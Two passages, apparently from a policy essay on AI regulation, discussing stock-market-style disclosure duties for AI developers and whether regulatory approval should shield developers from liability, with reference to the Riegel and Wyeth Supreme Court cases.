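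Disclosure would help most if somebody used it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for extending to AI developers the rules that have applied in American stock markets since the 1930s, which require companies to publish regular reports and announce important events promptly. In this case, the published results might show that testers had attacked the safeguards for only ten days, and a bank's security team might then keep the model away from its payment systems. But most customers would not read the report, and the criminals could be using the model against companies that had never bought it. An auditor could discover in April that the promised monitoring was not working, but could not switch the model off.

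A country could use all four together, but it would then have to decide whether a licence protects the developer in court. The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on FDA approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that approval of a heart device blocked many of an injured patient's claims. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval of a drug's label did not stop a musician who had lost her arm from suing the manufacturer. If AI law followed *Riegel*, a developer would have less reason to keep looking for weaknesses after its model passed the required tests.
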